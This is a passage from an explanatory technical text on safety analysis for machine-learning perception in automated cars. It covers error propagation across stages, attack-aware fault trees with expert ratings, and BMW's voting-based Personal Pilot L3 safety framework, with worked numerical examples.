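The sum covers the times tⱼ of all earlier errors in the preceding stage. Each of these errors causes an average of α further errors, and β determines how quickly its effect fades. Each pair of connected components can have its own α and β.

The test has two components in the first stage, each making 0.2 errors per unit of time, and one in the second stage with λ₀ = 0.5. Both α and β are 0.3. An error in the first stage therefore immediately raises the second-stage component's error rate by 0.09, and the increase halves about every 2.3 units of time. In the long run, the second-stage component makes 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 errors per unit of time. An analyst who attributed all of these errors to that component alone would overestimate its own error rate by about a quarter.

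Recorded errors aren't labelled by whether they started in a component or came from an earlier stage, so Pan and colleagues estimate this from the timing. In 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 time units each, a standard estimation method gave averages of 0.48 for λ₀ and just under 0.30 for each α, close to the true values. The data were simulated from the same model, so the test confirms that the estimation works but doesn't show that errors in real cars fade exponentially.

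Pan and colleagues justify the fading by pointing out that new data keep replacing old data. This is plausible for perception, but less so for a controller, because a car that has steered to the edge of its lane stays there until it steers back. In the model, errors pass only forward from one stage to the next. The effects of errors in parallel components add up, so the model has no equivalent of an AND gate for two redundant detectors.

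### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial input is designed to make a network go wrong, such as a pattern of stickers on a stop sign. In the tree for missed stop signs, stickers had a probability of 0.001 per sign. Engineers could estimate this by counting signs on ordinary roads, but the count would not predict attacks, because their frequency depends on who wants to cause harm and how hard it is. That frequency could change suddenly if somebody published a pattern that works.

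Steiner adds attacks to an existing component fault tree. The analyst looks for events that an attacker could also cause, especially where a component communicates with the outside world. For example, an infrared laser pointer could blind a robot's distance sensor. The analyst puts an OR gate above each such event and connects the gate to a new input port, which represents the vulnerability. The port leads to a separate attacker element containing the attacks. If engineers learn of a new way to exploit an existing vulnerability, they need to edit only that element.

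Steiner applied the method to an off-road robot, an adaptive cruise control, a farming system and an infusion pump. It revealed further causes of failure in all four, and some failure scenarios required only an attack.

Steiner advises against giving attacks probabilities. Companies seldom report successful attacks, so there is little data. An attack's steps are also not independent, since someone who has broken into a network will probably try the next step. Experts instead rate each step as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), based on factors such as its cost and the access it requires. An AND gate takes the lowest rating among its inputs, because the least likely step limits the whole attack, and an OR gate takes the highest. Ordinary failures keep their probabilities, so a result can have both a probability and a rating.

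In Steiner's example, a controller produces a value that is too high:

| Minimal cut set | Probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| controller malfunctions | 10⁻⁹ | none |
| attacker gets in through the wired network | none | low |
| attacker gets in through the wireless network | none | low |
| attacker falsifies the sensor value AND there is no error handling | 10⁻⁷ | low |

This gives the top event a probability of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ and a rating of "low". The probability leaves out the two cut sets that consist only of attacks, so it is not the probability that the controller's output is too high. For the last cut set, 10⁻⁷ is an upper limit, because the combination cannot be more probable than missing error handling unless the attack also disables the error handling.

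The rating is only a label for expert judgement. Steiner offers another rule for cases with several attackers, which divides each rating by 3 and combines the results as if they were probabilities. Three "low" attacks then give 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70. Multiplying by 3 and rounding up gives 3, so the top event is "high". Steiner acknowledges that this rule tends to overestimate on short scales. The rule treats "low" as a one-in-three chance, although no expert has estimated that probability.

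Steiner recommends adding safeguards until no cut set consists only of attacks. For the stop sign, a second camera would help little, as with ordinary stickers. A map of stop signs would be better, since the car would then miss the sign only if the pattern fooled the network and the sign was missing from the map. If one sign in 1,000 is missing from the map, the probability of missing a given sign is at most 0.001. The analyst should not lower this figure by multiplying it by a guessed attack rate, because an attacker with a copy of the map could target the signs it lacks.

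### BMW's safety framework

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver must take over when prompted. Werling and colleagues explain its safety method using a simplified design and figures chosen for clarity rather than the real system's data.

In the main example, a stopped vehicle protrudes into the car's lane. Radar, camera and lidar each have their own neural network for tracking objects, followed by a simple distance check. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels request it.

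Werling and colleagues set a maximum failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. To demonstrate this by testing the complete car, engineers would need about two million encounters without a failure, and the situation arises only about once in 50 hours of driving. The structure of the system can reduce the amount of testing. In another example with the same voting rule, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(tests + 2), so that a channel with no misses does not get a probability of zero. The system fails if at least two channels do:

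p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Tests of the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same figure. The hundredfold reduction in testing comes from assuming that the channels are independent. If no two misses coincided in the 1,000 tests, the same method would give a double-miss probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.001.

Werling and colleagues make this simplification only in their first analysis. They then look for conditions that affect several channels, which engineers can easily overlook. In a constructed example, the angle of the stopped vehicle matters only when the car is moving fast, so 100 tests that change one condition at a time, starting from low speed, do not reveal its effect. A set of 96 tests that covers all combinations reveals it. They also advise keeping a condition with a weak effect if it influences more than one channel.

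The conditions go into a Bayesian network for each hazardous scenario. Data from customers' cars show how often the conditions occur, test drives show how they affect the sensors, and accident statistics give the risk of injury. The model uses the distance at which each channel detects the vehicle instead of "detected" or "missed". The voting rule takes the middle value, so if the channels detect the vehicle at 60, 45 and 20 metres, the second request comes at 45 metres. A fault tree with a threshold of 50 metres would count this as a complete failure, although the car might still stop in time or hit the vehicle at a much lower speed.

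A computer draws 100,000 random cases from the network and calculates the average risk of injury. In the example, the rate of severe or fatal injuries from this one scenario is about seven times the total rate for human drivers. The simulation shows that the car's speed contributes most to the risk, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane.

Within the framework, the engineers still use fault trees, or Markov models, for random hardware failures, and Werling and colleagues recommend them for early estimates when there are few data. The framework assigns no probability to programming faults, which the developers control through the design and testing procedures in ISO 26262. After release, a team investigates unexpected clusters of emergency manoeuvres and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. Werling and colleagues report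 that the system is performing as expected in the field but give no figures.

The method depends on using the networks only to track objects. The distance checks and the voting are simple enough that Werling and colleagues assume they work exactly as specified. If one learned controller replaced everything between the sensors and the brakes, engineers would have no voting rule from which to calculate the system's failure probability. Without another source for such a rule, they would have to test the complete car two million times.
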